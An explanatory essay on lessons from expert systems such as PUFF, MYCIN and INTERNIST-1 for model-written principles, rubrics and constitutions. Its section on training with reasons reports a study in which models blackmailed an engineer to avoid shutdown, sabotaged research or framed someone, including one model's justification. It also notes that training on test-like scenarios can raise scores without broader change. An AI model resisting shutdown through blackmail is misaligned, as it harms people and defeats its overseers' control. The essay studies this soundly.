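# What expert systems teach about letting AI models write expert principles

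## Expert systems, tacit knowledge and model-written principles

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules or facts that its builders took from experts. Engineers built these programs from the 1970s to the 1990s for tasks like diagnosing infections and configuring computers, and they got the rules mostly by interviewing specialists. The rules took a lot of labour to write, failed on cases nobody had foreseen, and went out of date. Developers are now using written rules again, in a looser form, to train and grade language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. These rules are principles in ordinary language, and sometimes a model writes them, which would once have been a job for an expert. Whether the old problems return depends on what caused them, and people disagreed about the causes from early on.

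### One rule and the people behind it

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) begins with PUFF, a program that Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Instruments record the volume and flow of air as a patient breathes in and out through a tube, and PUFF turns the readings into a diagnosis for the referring physician. Under one of its 55 rules, roughly paraphrased, PUFF concludes with a confidence of 0.9 that a patient's airway obstruction is emphysema if the obstruction is at least mild, the passage of gas from lungs to blood is at least mildly impaired, total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted figure, and the share of air left in the lungs after breathing out is at least 10 points above prediction.

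The 55 rules make up the rule base, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies them. PUFF's engine worked backwards from a possible diagnosis. It looked up the rules that would establish the diagnosis and checked their conditions against the patient's data. If a condition, such as the severity of airway obstruction, was itself the conclusion of another rule, the engine went to that rule first. The engine came from MYCIN, an earlier program for infectious diseases, with the medical rules removed. Because the engine could be reused, building a new system mainly meant getting new rules.

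That work, called knowledge elicitation, required two people, a lung physiologist at the hospital and a knowledge engineer. The engineer questioned the physiologist, wrote down the rules and ran them. They used 100 cases, chosen to span the various disease states, and added rules as they went. Feigenbaum reports that the physiologist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by gaps in the rules and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them. PUFF was then tested on 150 cases that neither the physiologist nor the engineer had studied while writing the rules. Its conclusions agreed with an expert's in about 90 to 100% of these cases, depending on the disease and on how strictly a match was defined. Agreement with an expert is a limited standard, because a program that reproduces the expert's mistake is counted as correct. The whole process took under 50 hours of the expert's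 time.

### The bottleneck

Fifty hours does not sound like much of an obstacle, but the complaint came from an older and larger project, DENDRAL, which the Stanford group began in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *Knowledge Engineering*, a later chapter by members of the group, traces the word "bottleneck" to their early experience with DENDRAL and cites their 1970 paper. In the first version of the program, even simple facts were written into the code. For example, a function returned 12 for the atomic weight of carbon, and somebody had to rewrite it whenever a new element came up. Moving the facts into tables fixed that, but left the harder problem of finding out what a chemist knows.

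By 1977 Feigenbaum was calling the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful applications. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck is the claim that expert systems are limited by the difficulty of obtaining and encoding expert knowledge, not of computing with it. Support for this comes from his claim that a program's problem-solving power depends mainly on its specialist knowledge and only secondarily on its inference method. If that is right, a faster or more sophisticated inference engine will not make up for knowledge missing from the rules.

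*Knowledge Engineering* attributes some of the slowness to the conversations between engineer and expert. The engineer knows far less about the field than the expert does, and the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably too coarse for expert-level work. The rest came from repetition. The expert proposes a rule, the engineer enters it and reruns the old cases, they discuss whatever broke, the expert tries new cases, and they start again. PUFF may have avoided the worst of this because it covered one kind of test in one laboratory, and its reports had a standard form.

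It is harder to settle how much the bottleneck explains the later decline of expert systems. In *Knowledge Acquisition*, a retrospective on his website, Tom Gruber, who worked on the problem as a graduate student in the 1980s, calls it the main reason these systems never became ubiquitous. He also notes that businesses could use ordinary databases instead, which were far easier to build and maintain. *Knowledge Engineering using Large Language Models* (Allen, Stork and Groth, 2023) puts more weight on problems that arose after the rules were in place. By the early 1990s, it says, the systems were clearly expensive to maintain and hard to adapt when requirements changed. The maintainers of XCON, which configured computer orders, were familiar with these problems. Both accounts are retrospective, and neither separates how hard it was to acquire rules from how hard it was to maintain them.

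The Stanford group also tried to get rules without asking experts. Their program Meta-DENDRAL took measurements from known molecules and searched for rules that would account for them. Feigenbaum reports that in some tests it recreated rule sets the group had earlier got from its chemists. Rules that an algorithm derives from cases with known answers, as Meta-DENDRAL did, are called induced rules, while rules that an expert states and a person writes down are called elicited rules.

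### What experts cannot tell

Some of the difficulty came from the experts themselves. Feigenbaum wrote that much of their knowledge is private because the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing," not because experts withhold it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*). Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state.

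The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists, argued in 2010 that "tacit knowledge" covers several different things. He calls tacit knowledge relational if it could be stated but has not been. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate this kind with an early gas laser. Scientists who built one from circuit diagrams naturally stood the capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. That kept the connecting lead short, so it impeded the sudden pulse of current less. This explanation became common knowledge and was written down only later. A patient interviewer might have learned of the habit, if not the reason for it. But people in an active field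 keep developing such know-how, so interviews would never capture all of it.

Somatic tacit knowledge, in Collins's terms, is bodily skill. A cyclist can balance without knowing the physics, and being told it would not help. Collective tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a community. Cycling through traffic takes a sense of what local drivers and cyclists expect of each other, which differs from city to city and which people pick up by living there. Somatic knowledge often doesn't matter for a program that gives advice in words, so the serious difficulty is collective knowledge, which Collins argued as early as 1990 that expert systems could not contain.

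Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of early AI, had a more radical objection. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises his 1972 argument that AI built on symbols and rules was bound to fail, because skill is bodily know-how, tied to the situation at hand, which no set of rules can capture. Polanyi's expert might be following a rule without being able to put it into words, but Dreyfus thought there was no such rule. In his view, experts no longer follow rules as beginners do, and instead respond to the situation as they see it. If so, an expert who gives an interviewer a rule is probably remembering a textbook or improvising.

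The knowledge engineers had a practical answer that works even if Dreyfus was right about psychology. A rule base has to reach the conclusions an expert would reach on the cases that come in, but it doesn't have to reach them the same way. Feigenbaum thought that private knowledge could be uncovered by "careful, painstaking analysis", as long as the expert was working through a large number of very specific problems. PUFF's results on 150 fresh cases are the right sort of evidence for that. They are good evidence about lung-function tests, but count for less in a field where nobody can assemble a hundred cases that cover the range of problems.

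An approximation fitted to cases can also be brittle, meaning that it fails sharply on cases outside those its rules were written for. The program cannot detect that it has passed its limit, so it gives no warning. If the tube leaks during a patient's test, a technician may think the numbers look odd. PUFF, unless somebody had written a rule about leaks, would work through its rules and print a diagnosis in the usual format. *BC Protocol* (2026), which proposes a way to collect training material from conversations between two experts, says that 1980s knowledge engineering failed to scale because it was brittle in open-ended settings and because forcing an expert's judgement into if-then form loses some of it.

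### Principles for language models

Principles no longer need to be written as if-then rules, because a language model can act on a sentence like "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty". Developers now write a great deal of guidance this way. A constitution is a list or document of principles used to train or judge a model, usually across many kinds of question. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an answer to a particular question or kind of question. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of criteria a rubric might include, such as whether a scientific paper compares its method to appropriate baselines, or whether a story is economical with words. A generated principle is a guideline that a language model wrote in ordinary language to steer or judge answers, and it can go into a constitution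 or a rubric.

Developers use such texts in training and evaluation. In both, a judge model (a language model that scores or compares answers) reads the principles and scores another model's answers. Training then adjusts that model to make high-scoring answers more likely, while evaluation only produces a grade, without changing the model. A bad principle does more lasting damage in training because it shapes the model's later answers to everyone.

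The practice of training on written principles goes back to Constitutional AI, a method that researchers at Anthropic published in December 2022. People chose a list of principles, and a model applied them in two stages. In the first, the model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer using a principle from the list, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. These picks served as preference data, replacing human judgments about which answer was less harmful. The researchers trained a scoring model on them and used its scores for further training.

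When principles are generated, a model also chooses them, or at least drafts them. AutoMetrics, a tool that Spangher and colleagues use, gives a language model some texts with their outcomes and prompts it to propose criteria that would predict those outcomes. In their version, the model then receives the examples that its criteria got wrong and proposes more criteria. The PUFF sessions followed a similar loop, but here a model takes the knowledge engineer's role and the expert contributes only through a record of past decisions.

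Another change is that a judge model now applies the rules instead of an inference engine. In PUFF, a lung capacity of 109% always fails a condition set at 110%. A principle such as "economical with words" has no such threshold, so the judge model has to interpret it. This could reduce brittleness, because a judge model might detect that a case is strange where PUFF's engine could not. But nobody can inspect a judge model's interpretation the way they could check an expert system's reasoning. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that if an expert system's facts and rules were correct and its engine sound, its conclusions followed by steps that anybody could inspect.

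*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that language models succeeded where expert systems failed because their expertise stays in numerical parameters and never had to be made explicit. According to the paper, rules captured only the "shallowest, most regularized layer" of what experts know. The paper is polemical, and "shallowest" seems unfair to PUFF. But if its main point is even partly right, a model that writes out principles will lose some of what it has learned, as experts did when they put their knowledge into rules.

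### Was the knowledge in the text?

King is much more hopeful, and attributes the old failure to three problems: experts often could not articulate what lay behind their judgements, somebody had to convert what they did articulate into formal rules by hand, and most explicit human knowledge was in books and papers that machines could not read well enough to extract it. Language models can read these texts, so King concludes that the bottleneck "can now be overcome". In King's proposal, a model extracts claims and conditions from the scientific literature and translates them into formal statements, other software checks these for consistency and links them to their evidence, and people or experiments deal with whatever remains unresolved. King concedes that extraction still goes wrong, especially with complex tables and conditions that a paper leaves implicit.

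This convincingly addresses two of King's three causes. The first remains, because experts presumably did not put in their papers what they could not articulate.

Collins and Thorne base their argument on that gap. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. One called it "professionally done", but they all ignored it. Their reasons included an unfamiliar author and journal, something about the style, and a journal and author list that mostly cited each other. A rule for the last of these could count self-citations, but Collins and Thorne doubt that anyone could say where to set the cut-off, and their own paper cites Collins often. Physicists learn to make such judgements through apprenticeship and conversation in small groups, which language models don't take part in.

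They concede that a model might reach similar verdicts from the written record alone, since fringe ideas leave a faint statistical trace there. But they object that a filter based on what is common in print would also reject the rare new idea that deserves a hearing. That may be so, but their argument rests on how physicists acquire their judgement, and a model could conceivably reach the same judgement another way. *Grading the Unspoken* (2026) supports the premise for another area of physics. It observes that a substantial part of working knowledge in quantum field theory and string theory is passed on through research practice and informal discussion, so it tests models on questions that experts wrote to require those unwritten steps.

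Besides text and interviews, models can also learn from records of what experts decided. Cho and colleagues start from the idea that tacit knowledge shows in behaviour even when its owner cannot explain it, and had a model infer teachers' decision steps from their replies to pupils' mistakes. Spangher and colleagues try to measure how much of such a record can be put into words. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, including paper acceptances, merged software changes and votes on short stories. One kind of model learned to predict the judgements from the texts. Another used only each text's scores on criteria that discovery algorithms, working with language models, had proposed. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria accounted for at least 85% of the preference that could be predicted. In a second group of fields, which includes peer review and creative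 writing, they accounted for between 61 and 85%. The shortfall tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, which Spangher and colleagues consider consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. They tested several rival explanations for the shortfall, but do not claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge.

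## MYCIN: rules recorded without their reasons

MYCIN, whose inference engine PUFF later borrowed, advised physicians on treating serious infections. Its builders at Stanford began with bacterial infections of the blood and later added meningitis. A physician treating either illness often has to choose a drug before the laboratory identifies the organism. So the program used whatever the physician could tell it to work out which organisms were likely, then looked for drugs that would cover them. By about 1980 it had some 400 rules.

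### Entering a rule

*Knowledge Engineering* reproduces a session from 1974 in which a user adds one rule. The user typed NR, for "new rule", and the program named it RULE200 and prompted for its conditions. The user entered that the organism is a gram-negative rod (rod-shaped and negative on a standard staining test), that it is anaerobic (unable to grow where there is oxygen), that it came from the blood, and that it probably entered the body through the GI tract. The user then entered the conclusion, that the organism is probably a bacteroides, and rated its certainty 9 on a scale of 1 to 10.

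MYCIN translated the rule into its internal code, then back into English for the user to check. The new version had five conditions, because the program stored the stain and the shape separately, and the 9 had become "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)". The user typed YES to confirm it. This check could catch a misreading of the user's words, but the program never prompted the user to explain why the gut mattered, which is that Bacteroides normally live there. Authors could store a justification with a rule, but only as text, which MYCIN couldn't reason with.

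The expert and engineer then took the rule through a slow six-step loop that included rerunning old cases, discussing failures and trying new cases, until a substantial number of new cases had raised no problems. The builders sped up the loop with a library of test cases that ran overnight and a record of every change in the program's advice. In the early years, though, they spent much of their time outside the loop, rewriting code to handle new kinds of knowledge and trying to understand how the experts approached infectious disease as a whole.

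The loop compares the program's advice with what the expert would have said, so a rule can pass that test indefinitely without anyone writing down why it is right.

The builders also had to qualify two of their initial assumptions. They had assumed that rules were independent enough for an expert to write a new one without looking at the rest, but some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mostly because they found it hard to assign certainty numbers in isolation. It is easier to rank a piece of evidence between two others by strength than to decide that it deserves 0.6. The builders had also assumed that experts could ignore how the program chose rules and combined their certainties, but an expert sometimes had to know how a rule would be used and how it would affect the final answer in order to write it properly.

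### TEIRESIAS

One attempt to speed up the loop was TEIRESIAS, a program that took over part of the engineer's job. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes a session with it. MYCIN had named two likely organisms for a patient, and the expert objected to one of them, *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which had applied partly because MYCIN had not determined the organism's broader family. The expert said it should have been able to. TEIRESIAS then listed the rules that might have determined the family and marked the condition that had failed in each. The expert judged all of them correct, so a rule had to be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for one that would determine the family for this patient. It misinterpreted the expert's first attempt, turning two lines of English into four conditions, and the expert corrected the result in an editor.

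Davis had staged the error by deleting an existing rule, so the session shows how the tool works but not how often it would succeed on real gaps. But he had a good argument for working this way. A physician filling one precise gap, with a patient's details on the screen, may come up with a rule that nobody has ever stated. TEIRESIAS therefore partly addresses the problem of experts who know more than they can say. It didn't collect the reasons behind rules, because it asked only whether a rule was correct and which conclusion was missing.

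According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the specialists working with the group never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS. The builders still considered the experiment highly successful, and much of the TEIRESIAS code went into EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN without the medical rules. They also experimented with programs that automatically checked rules for contradictions and gaps.

### How good the advice was

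The evidence for MYCIN's advice is better in one respect than the evidence for PUFF's, because the judges came from outside and did not know whose work they were judging. An earlier study of MYCIN's advice on blood infections lacked that protection, and its specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in a medical journal in 1979, describes the second attempt. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, chosen to cover several kinds of the disease. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions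 per case.

Eight meningitis specialists at other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and nobody had told the specialists that one prescriber was a computer. A specialist counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched what they would have prescribed or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
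|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, and ten cases is a small sample. Its score of 65% looks worse than it was because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The physicians who had treated the patients equalled MYCIN on two of the three measures, but they did so by prescribing heavily, giving two or three drugs in eight cases. In six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

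MYCIN never went into clinical use. The builders had intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they retired the infectious disease rules in 1978, before the evaluation was published. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book about the project, attributes the decision to unanticipated lessons about putting a program into a clinic, and describes MYCIN's decisions as excellent. Yu and colleagues had left open several practical questions that they could not answer from good prescriptions for ten written summaries, including whether physicians would accept the program, whether patients would do better, what it would cost and what the legal position would be.

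### Teaching from the rules

If MYCIN's rules contained what the experts knew, students should have been able to learn from them. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to test this. GUIDON presented a case, let a student ask for information and propose a diagnosis, and compared the student's answers with MYCIN's rules. It had about 200 rules of its own for conducting the lesson.

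Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes the exchange that changed his mind about the project. A student suggested that *Neisseria* bacteria might be causing a patient's infection and cited the patient's age, 34, as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. Clancey was surprised, because one of MYCIN's rules did name *Neisseria* for patients between 15 and 55. But that rule had other conditions, and GUIDON would reject any evidence the student offered until MYCIN had settled all of them.

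Programming GUIDON to accept any fact mentioned in a relevant rule would not have fixed this. Another rule linked a different organism, *Diplococcus*, to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. Age had no medical bearing on that organism, and the condition only kept the program from asking whether a child drinks. So age was evidence in one rule and a filter in the other, but the two conditions looked exactly the same. The people who wrote the rules knew the difference, but the rule language gave them no way to mark it.

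MYCIN's explanation facility let a physician reply to a question by typing WHY. The program then displayed the rule that would use the answer, and typing WHY again displayed the rule that would use that rule's conclusion. This explained how the program would use the information, but not why any of the rules was true, which students also needed to know.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under 8. In 1975 he wrote an essay asking why the rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why it was correct.

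Clancey supplies the missing steps in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the book version of a 1983 paper. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth, and it can leave the child with blackened permanent teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN contained neither the chemistry nor the social preference. Clancey calls such knowledge the support for a rule. He found that two other kinds of knowledge were also missing, structure and strategy. Structure is how the facts in a rule relate to other facts. For example, a patient's age belongs with pregnancy among the things that can rule out a drug. Strategy is the plan for when to consider a rule. A physician who hears that a patient is four years old thinks of withholding tetracycline only later, when choosing between drugs.

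The support matters most when somebody ought to break the rule. Suppose that a young child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline is the only drug available. A physician who knows that the rule protects the child's teeth will prescribe it anyway. MYCIN could not weigh the child's teeth against the child's life, because neither was in the rule. An engineer could have added an exception for this case, but somebody would have had to anticipate this and every other exception. Expert systems are brittle partly because a rule without its reason works as long as the circumstances behind it stay the same, but the program cannot detect when they have changed.

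They sometimes do change. Clancey recalls an outbreak around San Francisco of a form of meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area, so patients were catching it at home. Physicians could make sense of these cases because only the route of infection was new. MYCIN could not have diagnosed them, because its rules connected findings directly to organisms, without a model of how an infection comes about.

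Missing reasons also made the rules hard to change. The original authors knew what they had meant, but Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that other people found the rule set difficult to modify. When he reorganised it for a new program, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the original authors to work out what individual conditions were for. One rule was a table giving certainties for four kinds of meningitis at five levels of protein in the spinal fluid. An expert could summarise it by saying that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. A newcomer with only the table would not know which numbers they could safely change. Similarly, Clancey's later papers give the age limit for tetracycline as 7 instead of 8. The rule gives no basis for choosing between the two, but somebody who knew the reason for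 the limit could look up when children's teeth form.

When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they often could not, so carelessness does not fully explain the missing reasons. Other times they produced an explanation so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not been using it. The steps between age and tetracycline are the same for every patient, so an experienced physician doesn't need to go through them. Clancey also did not think that a program should always reason from causes. A student who worked out every case from first principles would be slow, and physicians mostly go straight from findings to likely diagnoses. They turn to causes to explain an oddity or to check that everything fits.

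### Clancey's second thoughts

Ten years after the 1983 paper, Clancey still thought the distinction between support, structure and strategy held up, but he had changed his mind about what a justification is. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) says he had originally seen it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but now preferred to call it a "design rationale". People can construct any number of arguments for or against a rule, and which ones matter depends on the circumstances in which someone is using it. A useful rationale would therefore record what was wrong with the previous version and how people discovered this while using it. He suggested keeping these records with a library of cases.

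In an example from the earlier paper, medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists later discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember a sound rule. Anyone who used the explanation to decide when to make exceptions to the rule would be reasoning from a mistake.

He also saw a drawback in spelling everything out. NEOMYCIN had a rule of thumb to ask general questions before specific ones. A programmer could replace it with the conditions that justify it, such as the physician being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. But then the program needs data on how rare the finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry, and it will no longer apply the rule in some situations where the rule would have helped.

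A language model can write a plausible reason for any principle in seconds, whereas MYCIN's builders had to get each reason from a busy specialist. If Clancey's later view is right, though, such a reason is less useful to store with a principle than the wrong answer that led somebody to add it. A model asked to write principles from scratch has no such case to record.

### Training on reasons

Unlike MYCIN, a language model can use a reason written in ordinary words. It has probably also read about tetracycline and teeth, so it may supply the reason itself when a rule comes without one, although that reason may be wrong. Researchers can now test whether reasons improve a model's behaviour.

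In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did so at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their test places a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the model learns from company email that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

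The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as ones about honesty or deferring to people, and removed those instructions before training. The model in these answers still resisted temptation but was more likely to discuss its values and why the act would be wrong. Training on the best set of these answers brought the rate down to about 3%.

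In a third set of examples, further from the test, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of this material (a token is a short piece of text) did as well as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. This is the more impressive result, since training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without changing much else. When Kutasov and colleagues trained only on aligned behaviour in test-like scenarios, the score improved but misbehaviour on separate audits did not fall. MYCIN's developers ran a similar risk whenever they adjusted rules until the system got a familiar set of cases right.

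It is less certain that the reasons caused the improvement. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out that step, the rate was 19%, about nineteen times higher. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on models that are now old. They had the most success when they combined explanations with examples of good behaviour, which is roughly how medical students learn.

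People wrote the principles in the constitution, and Claude wrote the dilemmas, the advice and, in other experiments, stories about AIs behaving well. The study is therefore evidence about lessons a model writes on human principles, and only indirectly about principles a model writes.

Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for another Anthropic team seven months later. He says that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers want, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best on particular tests, while Lindsey described such efforts in general. But it is a reason not to conclude from a rate of 3% that a model has grasped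 a principle. A more demanding test would use cases like that of the child with the fatal infection, where following a principle's wording defeats its purpose.

OpenAI has nevertheless moved towards giving reasons in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. People wrote this document too. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company retired much of the detailed guidance on style and reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company says more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter. Clancey made much the same case for giving a physician the reason behind the tetracycline rule.

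The revised Model Spec still sets firm boundaries, and the blackmail scenarios suggest why a developer would keep some. Models that chose blackmail often gave a reason. In one transcript, the model argued that it had to act because its purpose was to serve American interests and a shutdown would stop it from doing so. It reasoned from the purpose of its instructions to an exception, as the physician does with tetracycline, but it reached a terrible conclusion.

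## INTERNIST-1 and QMR: whose judgement was encoded

A group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1 during the 1970s. While MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection, INTERNIST-1 covered all of internal medicine and could diagnose several diseases in the same patient. Much of its medical judgement came from one physician, Jack Myers, who had chaired the university's department of medicine from 1955 to 1970. He had a photographic memory, and the best clinicians consulted him on cases they could not solve. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973, writes in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (2010) that Myers had a reputation as the "Sherlock Holmes" of American diagnosis.

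### Jack in the box

Myers worked with Harry Pople, a computer scientist who knew nothing about medicine. They went through dozens of published cases, and at each step Myers explained what the findings meant and why he was considering particular diseases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers compares the experience to psychoanalysis and recalls that people jokingly nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

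The first program Pople wrote from these sessions failed. It was slow and got stuck in loops, and Myers blames his own explanations. He had explained anatomy and the mechanisms of disease, as he would to a beginner, so that Pople could follow him, and Pople had built them into the program. A diagnostician knows, for example, that the liver sits just beneath the diaphragm, but seldom needs to think about it. Miller adds that the program looked for a single explanation of all the findings, so it never settled on an answer when a patient had two unrelated diseases.

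MYCIN suffered because its rules lacked reasons, whereas here the reasons made the program unusable. Myers and Pople replaced it with something much simpler.

### Scoring a disease

INTERNIST-1 had a profile for each disease, listing the symptoms, signs, test results and background facts that go with it. Each finding had two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding suggested the disease. A 0 meant the finding was too common to help, and a 5 meant it pointed to this disease alone. The frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, fever had a frequency of 4 but an evoking strength of 0. Most of these patients have a fever, but so do people with many other illnesses.

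The finding itself has a third number, the import, which reflects how important it is to explain that finding in any patient. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) gives the points for each value.

| Points for a value of | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evoking strength, if the patient has the finding | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
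| Frequency, if the patient lacks the finding | n/a | −1 | −4 | −7 | −15 | −30 |
| Import, if the patient has a finding that is not in the profile | n/a | −2 | −6 | −10 | −20 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin, jaundice and a fever. The evoking strengths of these findings for alcoholic hepatitis are 2, 2, 1 and 0, so the disease scores 10 + 10 + 4 + 1 = 25. The patient's appetite is normal. Loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in this disease, so its absence takes off 15 points and leaves 10. If the patient also has a massively enlarged spleen, which is not in the disease's profile and has an import of 5, the score drops by another 40 to −30.

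A disease's score mattered mainly in comparison with the scores of its competitors, roughly the other diseases that could explain the same findings. The program accepted the leading disease once it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, slightly more than any single finding could contribute. If the lead was smaller, the program asked more questions. After accepting a disease, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest.

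The enlarged spleen in this example shows how much depended on whoever wrote the profile. Myers points out that when a profile omitted a finding, the program always treated the disease as not causing it. Forgetting to list one finding could therefore lower the score of a correct diagnosis by 40 points.

### How much of it was Myers

The nickname was only partly fair, because Myers, despite his memory, insisted on building the profiles from published research. A finding could go into a profile only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. A contributor, who might be a senior medical student, typically spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 articles on one disease, listed its findings, and took any inconsistencies to specialists. The project's clinicians then reviewed the draft in a seminar that Myers led. The frequencies also came from the literature,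 but the evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians. Miller and colleagues stress that both numbers were a shorthand for judgement, because the literature seldom contained real quantitative information.

An evoking strength depends partly on which patients a physician sees. Jaundice is more likely to mean alcoholic hepatitis in a clinic with many heavy drinkers. Myers saw other doctors' hardest cases, so his sense of what a finding suggests may have suited a referral hospital better than a family practice. Once about half the profiles existed, the team could check a new evoking strength against the values for other diseases with the same finding. Such checks would have made the numbers more consistent but would not have corrected a bias they all shared.

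Myers also refused to adjust profiles just to get a test case right. When the program missed a diagnosis, he looked for a gap in the profiles and filled it only if he found support in the literature. MYCIN's builders, by contrast, changed rules until the advice satisfied their expert.

This discipline took a lot of work. By 1982 the team had put in 15 person-years and had over 500 profiles, which they estimated covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Miller puts the total by 2010 at about 50 person-years. In the 1980s Pople designed a successor that could represent how an illness develops over time, but it needed far more detailed profiles. Myers replied that he had already given the project ten years' work and did not have another "person-century" left.

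A language model can draft a disease profile much faster than a person can. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, a 2026 study, used language models to write profiles of rare diseases. Two experts then rated the profiles of four of these diseases for accuracy, completeness, usefulness and specificity, without knowing where each profile came from. Here experts apply their judgement at the end of the process instead of the beginning, but somebody still has to choose them.

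### Tests on hard cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each case, an invited physician reasons through the evidence before a pathologist gives the diagnosis. Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on cases from 1969, a year they had not used during development. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 for which the program had a profile of every major diagnosis. These 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

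| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program did only slightly worse than the hospital's own clinicians, but clearly worse than the discussants. Pathologists had confirmed most of the reference diagnoses, which made them a better standard than agreement with an expert.

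However, the selection of cases makes the program look better than it would in practice. Miller and colleagues excluded cases whose diseases had no profile, reasoning that the program could not name those diseases and that they were no rarer or more complex than the others. This makes the test a fair measure of the existing profiles. But a physician with a puzzling patient cannot know in advance whether the disease has a profile, and in more than half of the 42 cases it did not. The researchers concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

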